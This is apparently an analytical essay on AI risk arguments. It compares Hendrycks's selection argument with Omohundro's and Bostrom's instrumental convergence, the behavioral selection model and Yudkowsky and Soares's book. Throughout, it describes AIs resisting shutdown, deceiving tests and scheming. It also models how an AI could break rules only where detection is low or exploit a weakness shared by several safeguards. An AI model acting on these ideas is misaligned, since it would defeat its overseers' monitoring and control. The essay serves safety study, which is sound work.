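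EJT thinks AIs might be much better than animals at keeping egoists out of groups of altruists. Among animals, an egoist can get into such a group by pretending to be an altruist, or two altruists can have an egoist child through a random mutation. AIs that could read each other's source code would be hard to fool. They would also want any AIs they created to share their goals, so altruists would be unlikely to produce egoists by accident.

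How well this would work depends on what an AI could learn by reading another's code. A neural network's behavior depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet reliably infer its motives from them. An AI could much more easily check that another AI is an exact copy of a model it already trusts. A group that admitted only such copies would be very cohesive, but its cohesion would come from kinship, and it would exclude humans.

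Even if group selection made AIs altruistic, they would be altruistic toward other members of their groups, and Hendrycks already expects AIs to cooperate with each other at humans' expense. Such groups succeed by excluding egoists, who take without giving, and humans would look much like egoists if they had nothing left to contribute. EJT's argument therefore weakens Hendrycks's general claim that evolution produces selfishness, but the AIs' altruism would protect humans only if it extended beyond other AIs.

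### Kindness that outlasts its usefulness

A commenter on the Alignment Forum quoted the philosopher Richard Joyce, who writes in *The Evolution of Morality* that "the output of an adaptation need not be adaptive." Selection produces psychological mechanisms, which sometimes lead to behavior that does nothing for fitness. Hendrycks's own example of this is the appetite for sugar and fat, which helped our ancestors survive but now makes people obese.

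The commenter saw two ways AIs might be kind to humans even when they gained nothing from it. They might learn altruism toward humans early on, while humans could still offer something in return, and it might prove "sticky", perhaps because lasting power structures preserved it. Or they might learn to be altruistic toward other AIs in such a general way that humans benefited too. People sometimes help animals that can never return the favor, which an analysis like Hendrycks's would not predict. On factory farming, an apparent counterexample, the commenter replied that somebody still has to explain why so many people want to abolish it.

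The commenter said that a closer look at this point would strengthen Hendrycks's argument, but did not claim that he was wrong. Hendrycks does need to look more closely. In his sections on reciprocity, kin selection and group selection, he asks whether kindness to humans would be adaptive for AIs, but showing that it would not be adaptive does not establish that AIs will be unkind.

It is less clear how long leftover kindness would last. Suppose 99 of every 100 AIs are kind to humans, and kindness reduces fitness by 1 percent. The kind AIs would lose their majority between 450 and 460 generations later. With human generations of 25 years, that would take more than 11,000 years, which may be one reason people have kept their concern for animals. But Hendrycks imagines AIs that modify themselves hundreds of times an hour. If each modification counted as a generation, the same change would take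 less than five hours.

The calculation assumes that some AIs start out unkind and that nothing stops them from spreading. If every AI were kind and corrected copying errors, there would be no unkind variants for selection to favor. Kind AIs in power might also prevent others from building unkind ones. Leftover kindness is therefore most likely to last if nearly all AIs have it at the start, or if the AIs that have it can limit competition.

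Such kindness might also be limited. Human concern for animals has saved some species and improved the lives of many pets, but people still raise and kill other animals on an enormous scale.

### Breeding humans for friendliness

Paul Christiano addressed a related question in 2022, the year before Hendrycks's paper, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which he wrote partly in response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster. He argues that natural selection is a fairly weak analogy for training an AI, because people can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy and leads to a different, much more tentative conclusion.

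Christiano imagines people breeding humans for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He thinks the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the range of behavior that humans show now. He expects the program to fail eventually, but he finds it plausible that if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully, it would break down only "at a level very far beyond current human abilities".

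Yudkowsky called the post as a whole a solid contribution. Years later, in an online discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares, a critic complained that they had never seen an answer to the point about breeding. A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute replied, giving a personal view. Tigers are hard for their prey to see because the prey cannot easily tell orange from green, but selection left them conspicuous to us. The staff member argued that developers likewise shape an AI only in the respects they test, and that it could turn out very strange in others. The staff member added that even dog breeders, who start with a familiar animal, could not produce pugs and bulldogs without breathing problems.

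The critic answered that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their training data, and that developers, unlike dog breeders, can supply billions of examples of what they want. To the critic, the important question was whether people would like the simplest pattern that fits the data. The staff member agreed that simplicity helps but would not rely on it, and thought that anyone who claims to know how to choose the right data must prove it.

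Pugs' breathing problems are a strange example of a hidden flaw, since anyone can hear them. Breeders have long known about the problems but keep breeding pugs because buyers like flat faces. This example is closer to Hendrycks's worry than to the staff member's.

Hendrycks could fully accept Christiano's remark, because Christiano imagines careful breeders who never stop selecting for friendliness, and Hendrycks says competition will prevent AI developers from acting this way. The remark does count against the idea that selection produces selfishness regardless of what people select for.

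### How much rule-breaking people have to catch

Christiano's breeders also have to notice unfriendly behavior. How often they would need to notice it depends on how much an AI gains and loses by misbehaving, as it does for an owner choosing between a careful agent and a ruthless one. The following invented example is a simple model of the kind Cowen asked for, with gains and losses measured in copies instead of dollars.

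Suppose an AI normally leaves one copy of itself in each generation. Breaking a rule adds 0.1 to its fitness if nobody notices and subtracts 0.9 if somebody does. If people detect a fraction d of violations, the average effect on fitness is

0.1 × (1 − d) − 0.9 × d = 0.1 − d

Rule-breaking therefore spreads only if people detect less than 10 percent of it. At 5 percent, a rule-breaker leaves 1.05 copies on average, and at 20 percent it leaves 0.9. Harsher punishment makes little difference, because even the maximum penalty, leaving no copies, raises the loss only from 0.9 to 1 and lowers the threshold to about 9 percent.

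On these numbers, developers can miss almost nine violations in ten, so their task looks easy. Hendrycks would answer that the detection rate will fall, because selection also favors AIs that are harder to detect. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them. People inclined to prey on others mostly restrain themselves when they might get caught, so they pass the inclination on. Volkswagen did something similar when it built cars that recognized an emissions test and polluted less until the test was over.

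A flexible AI could do the same. Suppose people detect 40 percent of violations in half of its tasks and 2 percent in the other half. An AI that broke rules in all its tasks would face an average detection rate of 21 percent and would die out. One that broke them only where the rate was 2 percent would gain 0.08 on those tasks and follow the rules on the rest. Developers can therefore learn very little from the average detection rate about an AI that can choose when to break rules.

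Selection can also replace clumsy rule-breakers with skillful ones, as in the earlier example of evasive systems that developers could not recognize. Hendrycks suggests that only a few AIs may be able to hide their intentions at first, but that deception will become more common because people will be less likely to turn those few off. In a hypothetical population of 100 AIs, 90 never break rules, nine break them with a 20 percent chance of detection, and one breaks them with a 5 percent chance. The share of rule-breakers falls from 10 percent to about 4 percent over the first 19 generations as the clumsy ones die out, and a developer who watched only the total would think during this period that the monitoring worked. The share then rises, returning to 10 percent after about 47 generations and reaching half after about 92.

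Checking an AI's beliefs for dishonesty might not solve this. Hendrycks draws on the biologist Robert Trivers, who argues that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. In one survey, 94 percent of academics said they were in the top half of their field, and presumably most of them believed it. An AI that sincerely believed a harmful plan was good for humans would pass even a perfect lie detector. It might also be a functional altruist by EJT's definition, since it could care about people and still be wrong about what helps them.

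Developers have one advantage over the societies that Boehm studied, which could punish only one offender at a time. If they catch one copy of an AI breaking a rule, they can withdraw every copy. If 100 copies each break a rule once, and each violation has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one is 99.4 percent. This assumes that detection is random and independent for each copy. If the AI can recognize when someone is watching, so can its copies, and the developer may not catch any of them.

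## Whether the argument restates instrumental convergence

People who are relaxed about AI often argue that machines will have no urge to survive or dominate, because such urges come from evolution and machines did not evolve. Boudry and Friederich, who cite Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun for this view, describe two answers to it. The first, instrumental convergence, is that even an AI that did not evolve would have reason to stay in operation and gather resources, since doing so would help it with almost any goal. The second, which is Hendrycks's, is that AIs will evolve. The two answers start from different premises, and either could be true if the other were false. The second can look like the first in Darwinian language because both predict AIs that resist shutdown and seek power.

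### A chess robot with no rivals

Stephen Omohundro gave the older answer in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), where he argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He set out the steps in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper. The argument applies to any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and whether or not the system uses neural networks. Such a system gains a lot from improving its own software, because a better algorithm will help it for the rest of its existence. But a change that accidentally altered its goal would make it work against its present goal from then on. It therefore has reasons to study itself, state its goal clearly and protect that goal from changes.

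Omohundro then argues that the system will try to make its choices consistent. A person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep traveling in circles, spending money without ending up better off. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can rule out such losses only by acting as if it gives every outcome a numerical value and maximizes the expected total. Omohundro concludes from this that the system will try to survive and acquire resources, because a robot can't play chess after people switch it off, and more time, energy and matter help with nearly any goal.

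Roboticists sometimes reply that they can always unplug the robot. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text on Omohundro's website, answers that a chess robot that expects someone to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to stop that person permanently. The robot's goal concerns only chess, so nothing in that goal counts against murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro says that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows the logic, although very smart people still argue with it.

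The logic's prediction depends on what the robot can do. Suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and there is a 10 percent chance that people will unplug it. If it does nothing, it can expect 900 wins. If it tries to disable the plug and succeeds, it gets all 1,000, but if it fails, people will certainly unplug it and it gets none. Resisting is the better choice only if the chance of success is above 90 percent. A weak robot would therefore cooperate, and the same robot would turn against its owners once it was capable enough, without any change in its goal. Bostrom expects this kind of reversal, and warns that an agent may cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its goal, but that its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn" if destroying humanity came to serve the goal better.

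The instrumental convergence argument can apply to a single agent with no copies, generations or competitors, but the agent must have a goal that lies partly in the future, see how shutdown would affect that goal, and be able to do something about it. Hendrycks's argument requires a varied population in which some systems spread more than others, though none of them has to have goals.

Someone can also hold the older view without sharing Hendrycks's view of evolution. In the abstract of a talk on biology, economics and AI, Omohundro (2009) describes the history of life as one of increasing cooperation, and says that biologists are extending the "selfish gene" view to account for this. He could be right about both this and the chess robot, because the robot's reasons for resisting shutdown don't depend on how life evolved.

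### Three test cases

The difference is clearest for a single capable agent without competitors, a situation Bostrom calls a singleton. Bostrom thinks an AI in this position would have reason to keep acquiring resources past a modest level, even without the desire for status that partly drives people to accumulate wealth. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use distant resources to build computers that plan better and defenses that protect the planet, and self-copying spacecraft would let it gather those resources with little effort.

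Bostrom even extends the argument to an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that it has made a mistake, and each check halves that chance. Ten checks bring it down to about one in 100,000, and an eleventh would still help slightly, so an agent with no better option would keep checking and acquire more resources to do so. Bostrom adds the condition that this must have no downside for the agent. That condition matters a great deal, because if every check had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking a paperclip, the agent would stop after 13 checks.

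Selection predicts nothing about a singleton, because with only one system there is no variation and the covariance in the Price equation is zero. Ellen would disagree, but only because he treats the parts of a single AI as a population. Hendrycks considers a singleton unlikely, since he expects AIs to improve gradually and in large numbers. That is a reason to worry more about other cases, but anyone who thinks a singleton is possible needs the older argument from instrumental convergence to explain why it would be dangerous.

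Instrumental convergence does not apply to small programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, with occasional errors, and plan nothing, because they have no goals that survival could serve. Selection does apply to them if there are thousands of them, and it should make the programs that are hardest to find and delete common. The liver fluke evolved in this way to drive ants up blades of grass, where sheep eat them, though it presumably knows nothing about either animal.

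A new kind of off switch could show whether selection or planning was at work. The switch would work on nearly all the simple programs, but if a few happened to be immune, they would multiply, and the immunity would spread over later generations. A planning agent could find out about the switch and prepare for it before anyone used it. Omohundro draws much the same contrast. He accepts that competition makes animals and companies more rational, because rivals exploit their mistakes. But competition can correct only the mistakes that rivals are exploiting now, whereas an AI that examines its own design can look for every weakness it might have.

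A large number of planning agents with modest goals is a harder case, because both arguments apply. Suppose each agent's goal is to keep one company's accounts in order for a year and then hand them over. Each agent has some reason to avoid shutdown before the year ends, but little reason to pursue power, especially if other agents would make power hard to gain. Bostrom allows that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources, and he says that rivals complicate his examples in ways nobody fully understands yet.

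According to the selection argument, the modest goals will not last. If customers renew the agents that take on extra work, and developers copy those agents, the typical goal will become more ambitious with each generation, even though no agent changes its own goal. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect this shift. If anything, it suggests that each agent will try to keep the goal it has.

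The two arguments therefore support different remedies. A developer worried only about instrumental convergence could try to build agents with limited goals, for which power is of little use. If Hendrycks is right, that developer will lose customers to companies with more ambitious agents, and the remedy will work only if nearly everyone adopts it. Bostrom and Omohundro do not make this claim, which is the best reason to deny that Hendrycks merely restates their argument. Whether the claim is true depends on how much more customers would pay for more ambitious agents, which cannot be determined from either theory.

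### Where Hendrycks relies on the AIs' own goals

Hendrycks's paper mixes the selection argument with instrumental convergence. His main story begins with selection, where agents with looser rules spread because they outperform agents with stricter ones. A few sentences later, he reasons from the agents' goals, saying that successful agents will gain power because it helps them achieve those goals, and that many will preserve themselves "since their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function". This is the argument about the chess robot, and it would hold even if nobody copied the agents.

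Later, when Hendrycks lists traits that might spread among AIs, he instead argues that self-preservation helps an AI propagate, because people are less likely to deactivate an AI that is awkward to remove, whatever its goals and even if it has none. He cites Omohundro for this passage, even though Omohundro derives self-preservation from goals. Hendrycks also says that an AI that fails to preserve itself is less likely to propagate "by definition". This is too strong because, as he explains in an appendix, an agent can sometimes spread its information better by sacrificing itself for others that resemble it.

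Hendrycks's passage on power-seeking combines the two arguments more closely. He writes that an agent with more influence and resources will be better at accomplishing "its creator's goals", so people will adopt it more widely. As in Omohundro's argument, power is useful for a goal, but here the goal is the creator's, and the agent spreads because the creator is satisfied. This version is easier to defend, since we know far more about what companies want than about what future AIs will want. But Hendrycks then adds that the agent could coerce its user into keeping it. A user who noticed this would hardly be satisfied, so the creator's goals would no longer explain why the agent spreads.

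He gives both reasons for deception in one sentence, saying that it could be a good way for an AI "to achieve its goals or propagate its information". These reasons are different. A salesbot may flatter customers because flattering bots sold more last year, without having any plan. If it flatters them so that they will not inspect it, it does have a plan, and will probably try something else if flattery stops working.

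In the appendix, Hendrycks insists that his view is different, and he contrasts "instrumental convergence" with "fitness convergence" in a table. He argues that power-seeking and self-preservation are distinct from selfishness because they can reduce fitness. An agent that hoards all its resources may do worse than one that spends some of them on offspring, and elephants evolve to be smaller and weaker in places without predators. This is correct, and it applies to AIs too. A cheap assistant that runs on every phone could be very fit without having much power, while a military system that commands an arsenal might never be copied. But if fitness and power can diverge this far, Hendrycks needs an additional reason to think that selection will make AIs seek power. In the main text, the reason is usually that power helps with somebody's goals.

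The two arguments conflict over fitness convergence, Hendrycks's prediction that AIs able to edit their own values will end up valuing fitness most. Omohundro and Bostrom both give reasons to doubt this. A chess robot that turned itself into a fitness maximizer could expect to play less chess, so it would refuse to make the change. Omohundro lists three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own goal, delete part of a goal to save storage space, or adopt a desire for revenge so that others would be afraid to harm it. Only the desire for revenge depends on other agents, and even that is very different from valuing fitness above everything.

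If instrumental convergence is true, a robot devoted to chess would compete about as hard as one devoted to fitness, much as Shulman's patient civilization would. So the more strongly instrumental convergence holds, the less reason there is to expect fitness convergence. Fitness maximizers could still take over if a few existed at the start and spread faster than everyone else.

### What would remain if instrumental convergence were false

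Hendrycks's argument depends partly on instrumental convergence, and philosophers still dispute how far that holds. If planning agents with different goals had no general tendency to want survival or resources, some steps of the argument would fail and others would be unaffected.

| Step in the argument | Reason that Hendrycks gives | If instrumental convergence were false |
|---|---|---|
| Companies keep AIs that are hard to remove | People deactivate the others first | Still holds |
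| Companies adopt AIs that gather influence and resources | Such AIs serve their creators better | Holds for tasks where resources help |
| AIs behave well in tests and badly afterward | This helps them achieve their goals or spread | Holds for fixed tricks, but not for deliberate waiting |
| AIs manipulate their overseers to gain more freedom | Power helps them achieve their goals | Fails as a general prediction |
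| AIs anticipate our attempts to contain them and defeat them | Intelligent agents will pursue selfish goals | Fails unless selection has already produced such goals |

Without instrumental convergence, the steps that still hold describe people who become dependent on systems they can no longer easily remove. That could be very bad, but the systems would not be working against anyone. The steps in which AIs act as opponents fail. Hendrycks says the danger is greatest if AIs intend to act selfishly, and he compares them with radiation, which spreads without trying to and does not plan around our efforts to stop it. To support those steps, he would have to show that selection alone can make AIs that spread like radiation act as opponents.

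Selection might make resistance to shutdown common even if it starts out rare. Suppose only 10 percent of planning agents have goals that give them a reason to resist shutdown. In each round, people retire half of the agents that do not resist and fail to retire any that do. After four rounds, 64 percent of the remaining agents are resisters. Under Omohundro's thesis, nearly all of the agents would be resisters from the beginning, but selection can make resisters a majority even when few agents resist at first. The example leaves out developers' corrections, which could cancel the increase, and it assumes that resistance always works. If people immediately retired any agent that resisted, selection would remove the resisters instead.

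Boudry and Friederich, who criticize Hendrycks's argument, treat instrumental convergence as a separate line of argument and place it "outside the scope" of their paper. That is reasonable in a paper about natural selection, but it limits what their comparison with domesticated animals can show. They argue that people who control which AIs reproduce need not end up with dominant ones. But an AI, unlike a dog, may be able to plan, and even an obedient AI that plans may notice that it can't carry out its orders once someone has switched it off. Their criticism, if correct, is a reason to worry less about natural selection, but it doesn't address the passages in which Hendrycks reasons from the AIs' goals.

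They begin their paper with a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, recorded between 2016 and 2019. He said that if people do not program AGIs correctly, natural selection will favor the systems that put their own survival first. Like Hendrycks's paper, the remark combines an initial programming error with later natural selection, so the idea was already circulating among AI researchers several years before Hendrycks wrote his paper.

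### The behavioral selection model

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris have proposed a behavioral selection model, which uses selection to predict an AI's motivations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to their original post, explains that selection acts on "cognitive patterns" inside an AI, roughly whatever in the system drives its choices. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. To predict which patterns will remain when people start using the AI, one graphs the consequences of its actions and looks for the patterns whose actions do most to get those same patterns selected. In a simple case, a pattern makes the AI pass a test, passing earns a reward, and the reward strengthens the pattern, which then influences the finished product.

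Three kinds of pattern would do well:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in the finished product for its own sake, or want something that leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want influence because it will give them power to pursue some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering users or writing code that handles only the cases in a test.

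In training, the best versions of a schemer, a reward-seeker and a kludge behave the same way. If a coding task has a loophole, for example, they will all use it. Their behavior differs after training. A schemer that reaches real users may disable oversight or influence how developers train its successors. A capable reward-seeker may find new ways to get its reward, which could also involve manipulating people or taking control. A kludge will probably keep flattering users and exploiting familiar loopholes, without trying anything very new. Developers who see a model exploit a loophole therefore can't tell from that alone which of the three it is.

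The model combines the two older arguments. Selection determines which patterns last, and instrumental convergence explains why schemers are among them, because almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to do whatever gets it selected. If instrumental convergence were false, selection would largely stop favoring schemers but would still favor fitness-seekers and kludges. Fitness-seekers are similar to Hendrycks's fitness maximizers, but he expects competition to make fitness maximizers dominant. In the model, fitness-seekers are only one of three kinds that training favors equally, for the same reason that competition may not favor a robot devoted to fitness over a chess robot.

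This argument does not replace Hendrycks's argument or instrumental convergence. The selection it describes happens mainly inside one developer's training process, so it would occur even if that developer had no rivals. That makes it a better guide to a particular model's motives than the market competition Hendrycks describes. But it does not explain Hendrycks's main subjects, which are why a developer would choose tasks that reward ruthlessness and why customers would prefer the resulting model. It also relies on instrumental convergence for the claim that an AI with a given goal will seek power.

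Since the three kinds do equally well, something other than selection has to decide between them, and it may be what the AI learned before developers trained it for its job. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that language models first learn to simulate many characters from text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a model might resist shutdown because the character it has learned would do so. This could happen without the model reasoning about its goals and without selection having removed compliant models. Developers could respond, as Marks and colleagues suggest, by adding better examples of AI characters to the training data.

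The follow-up acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out the effect of an AI's own reflection on what it wants, which might turn out to be the main source of its motives. The model also leaves out culture. People get much of what they want from other people rather than from evolution, and AIs may influence each other similarly once they have better memory and can communicate better. Their motives could then keep changing after release, in a population that no single developer controls. This is much closer to the process that Hendrycks describes, but current systems are poorly suited to it because they tend to lose coherence over very long tasks and their errors often accumulate.

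## Whether it is weaker than the argument from misaligned optimization

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one sufficiently capable AI would be enough to cause disaster, even without competition among AIs. The book is a full recent statement of the argument from misaligned optimization, not an assessment of Hendrycks's paper.

### Why one system would be enough

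Soares summarizes the case in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Developers grow AIs more than they design them. They understand the procedure that adjusts a neural network until it performs well, but not what the adjustments produce. When a model misbehaves, they can't fix it by finding a faulty line of code. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* compares this to trying to predict a person's behavior from their DNA. Engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights relate to its behavior than is known about how DNA relates to a person's.

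Good behavior in training can also come from the wrong motive, since a chatbot that wants users' approval may get ratings as high as one that wants to help. The difference may never show up in the ratings if none of the users who gave them was close to a breakdown. Soares thinks something like this explains why some chatbots have encouraged users' delusions. These chatbots recommend sleep when asked what to tell a person with symptoms of psychosis, but they have told people with such symptoms what those people wanted to hear. He infers that training gave the chatbots shallow drives that only roughly match what developers wanted.

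A slight mismatch does limited harm while a system is weak. A more capable system has more options, including many that never came up in training, and may pursue its odd drives in ways nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences would be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". The AI would use the world's resources for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect, even if it did not hate them.

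They also think developers will get only one try. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on a system that could. In his review of the book, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the conditions beforehand.

The claim that a serious mismatch is nearly certain is the most disputed step, because today's chatbots are helpful most of the time. Soares answers that this is no evidence either way, because a model that cares about people and a model with odd drives would both be helpful in ordinary use. That is true only if the two behave equally well. Suppose a caring model behaves well in 99 conversations out of 100 and an approval-seeking one in 95, and an observer starts out thinking the two equally likely. One good conversation lowers the probability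 of approval-seeking only to 49 percent, while one bad conversation raises it to 83 percent. But 100 good conversations in a row would lower it below 2 percent. Ordinary good behavior can therefore be good evidence of how a model behaves now, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would do with far greater abilities.

Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, published a critique of the book, which the LessWrong user S.K. reposted with comments. The critique compares Soares's reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office, because either generosity or a plot to poison everyone would explain the cookies. The comparison is not quite fair, because we trust the coworker based on knowing a lot about people, and the dispute is about whether we know enough about AIs to trust them similarly.

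Mechanize has a better objection to the evidence for "alien" drives. Yudkowsky and Soares cite blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery, all of which are familiar human faults. S.K. replies that human drives would be little comfort, because humans have committed genocide. If Mechanize is right, the book's prediction of utterly strange preferences has less support, but a very powerful system with ordinary human vices could still cause a disaster.

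### Evolution as a past trainer and as a continuing process

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as an example of training that went wrong. Like Hendrycks, they point to the human taste for sugar and fat, which became unhealthy once people could make Oreos and Doritos. Birth control is a more striking example, since people invented it even though selection had favored reproduction throughout human history. Soares says an observer of early humans would have noticed little wrong, except perhaps their enthusiasm for honeycomb.

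This analogy compares natural selection to training in a laboratory, and humanity to the resulting AI. Training can reward one thing and produce a mind that wants another. This could happen even if only one AI existed and nobody ever copied it. Hendrycks, by contrast, thinks selection is acting on AIs now and will continue after developers finish training them.

| | Evolution as a past trainer | Evolution as a continuing process |
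|---|---|---|
| Used by | Yudkowsky and Soares | Hendrycks |
| Counterpart of natural selection | Training inside a laboratory | Competition among companies and among states |
| Counterpart of the organisms | The AI that training produces | A population of AIs |
| What goes wrong | The AI wants something that training did not intend | The AIs that spread most are bad for people |
| When the process ends | When training ends | When competition ends |

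The two arguments are easy to confuse because both use evolution to predict dangerous AIs, but they have nearly opposite implications. Human history suggests that strong selection for leaving descendants can produce people who don't particularly want many. If the same is true of AIs, competition could favor AIs that spread without making them value spreading. That would count against Hendrycks's prediction that AIs will value fitness above everything else, though not against his more modest claims about behavior.

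But selection continues after people invent birth control. Suppose that one person in ten strongly wants a large family, that these people have twice as many children as everyone else, and that children take after their parents. After five generations, people who want large families would make up 78 percent of the population. The mismatch that Soares describes might therefore last only until selection has had time to act in the new conditions. Five human generations take more than a century, but AIs could go through five generations much faster.

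Yudkowsky can cite evolution as a past example of training that should worry us without contradicting his 2007 essay, in which he denied that corporations evolve in any strong sense. A training process can give a single mind the wrong goals whether or not AIs form an evolving population.

### Pope's critique

The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues against treating evolution as an earlier example of a training process. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, after which the methods that kept it safe no longer work. People who expect one often point to human history, because evolution shaped the human brain slowly and people then advanced far faster than evolution had ever changed them.

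Pope explains this by how much learning was lost before humans had culture. If a person's brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one small change to the genome. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Even if each generation passed on only one ten-thousandth of what it learned, Pope calculates, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

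AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of training millions of small models and deleting each one after it has learned something. An AI therefore could not gain as much by suddenly beginning to keep learning that used to be lost. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from those explosions, because they would never build cars that way.

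He also denies that people's indifference to spreading their genes is evidence that AIs will be indifferent to human values. Mechanize's critique similarly argues that evolution could change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, while training adjusts every weight in a neural network directly. Mechanize thinks a person's upbringing is a closer comparison to training, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

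This is a serious objection to treating human evolution as evidence about AI training, but it does not refute the argument from misaligned optimization. Soares also relies on theoretical arguments about training and on the strange failures of current models, neither of which depends on the comparison with evolution.

Pope's critique is much weaker against Hendrycks's argument. Pope compares two ways of shaping a single mind, whereas Hendrycks asks which finished systems companies will keep and copy. A company that keeps whichever agent earned the most money may not know how the agent earned it. If so, it is selecting about as crudely as nature does, no matter how precisely the developer trained each agent.

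Precise training also serves whatever purpose the developer has. A reader of Pope's earlier post, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, remarked that Pope seemed to assume that the people making AI "are shooting for alignment, not misalignment". The reader gave the example of Pope's advice not to reward AIs for bad actions. This is good advice for a developer who wants a safe AI, but Hendrycks fears that developers will reward some bad actions because they are profitable.

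Pope's critique matters to Hendrycks's argument in two ways. If developers can shape an AI's values through training as precisely as Pope thinks, they can also remove harmful traits precisely, and these corrections could cancel much of the effect of selection. Pope also argues that an example from evolution is relevant only if the same mechanism operates in AI development. The Price equation meets this standard, but it is not clear that Hendrycks's examples of lions and cuckoos do.

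Pope thinks AI progress could still become very fast, either because AIs do AI research or because they seek out training data that makes them more capable. He expects developers could experiment with both processes in advance and that most alignment methods would keep working. If he is right, a careful developer has less to fear from rapid progress. But rapid progress would mean more generations of AIs in a given time, so differences in how widely AIs spread would add up sooner.

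### What the selection argument adds and what it lacks

The selection argument needs many AIs, many rounds of copying and a failure to limit competition. The older argument from misaligned optimization is also demanding, since it requires a system powerful enough to defeat everyone, a goal that leads it to do so, and nobody able to stop it in time. But all of that could be true of the first such system, before selection has had time to act.

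Competition can make misaligned optimization more likely without any selection. Suppose 20 companies each build one extremely capable system, and each has a 5 percent chance of giving it a catastrophic goal. If the chances are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one company does so. The risk is higher because there are 20 attempts instead of one, even though no trait has spread and no company has copied another. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument can therefore explain much of the danger of an AI race without Hendrycks's theory.

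The selection argument also misleads people who take it as the whole problem, because it suggests that ending competition would remove the danger. Hendrycks disagrees, and warns in an appendix that people would have trouble selecting good traits even if there were only one AI, because it might exploit loopholes in its training or behave well only during tests. But these reasons come from the older argument about misaligned optimization. A government persuaded only by the selection argument might merge all the leading laboratories into one and consider the problem solved.

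The selection argument is stronger when some developers succeed at alignment, because other developers can still build less altruistic AIs that outcompete the aligned ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would also worry about those other developers, since their title includes the word "anyone". But for them, the danger comes from a careless developer whose AI is powerful enough to overcome everyone else and their AIs. Hendrycks gives a reason to worry about careless developers even if their AIs are no more powerful than the rest. If those AIs are cheaper or less restricted, they can gradually take over the market, and other developers may copy them.

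Its premises about markets are also familiar to people who distrust any claim about what an AI will want. Mechanize, for example, denies that there is a sharp line between AIs too weak to resist control and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. It points out that Microsoft is somewhere in between, hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. If AIs pass through a long intermediate stage like this, people can notice and correct problems, as they did with cars and planes.

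This objection is a problem for the book's claim that we get only one try, but Hendrycks's argument already assumes gradual progress. He thinks correction becomes harder during the intermediate stage because people come to depend on the systems that need it. He compares this to the internet, which nobody can now shut down and redesign from scratch, even though its designers could have made it more secure at the start. So even if Mechanize's picture is plausible, companies may not correct their AIs when doing so is expensive.

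Mechanize also argues that competition improved one safety property, controllability. Language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5, while companies were competing for customers who wanted models that follow instructions. This argument is weaker for harms that fall on people other than the customer.

Because the premises are familiar, readers can also easily accept a weaker conclusion than Hendrycks wants, such as that some AI products will be harmful. Concluding that AIs will displace humanity requires further claims about how powerful AIs will become and how they will behave, and a skeptic may reject those claims for the same reasons as before.

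### Different remedies

According to S.K.'s summary, the last chapters of the book argue for international coordination to stop anyone from creating superintelligence before researchers have solved alignment. Hendrycks also wants international cooperation, but mainly to remove competitive pressure, and he would combine it with other, imperfect safeguards.

He compares this combination to a stack of Swiss cheese slices, which can block light if their holes are in different places. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and their failures are independent. Only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three, so if AIs attempt 10,000, about ten succeed. A society can probably survive ten serious frauds or computer break-ins and strengthen its safeguards afterward, but it cannot do so if one of the ten actions is a successful takeover.

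Hendrycks disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about partial success in alignment. He thinks some misalignment is inevitable and wants to keep it small and correct it continually. Yudkowsky and Soares think keeping failures rare is not enough, because a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. It also matters whether the safeguards fail independently, since an AI that understands all three could look for a weakness they share.

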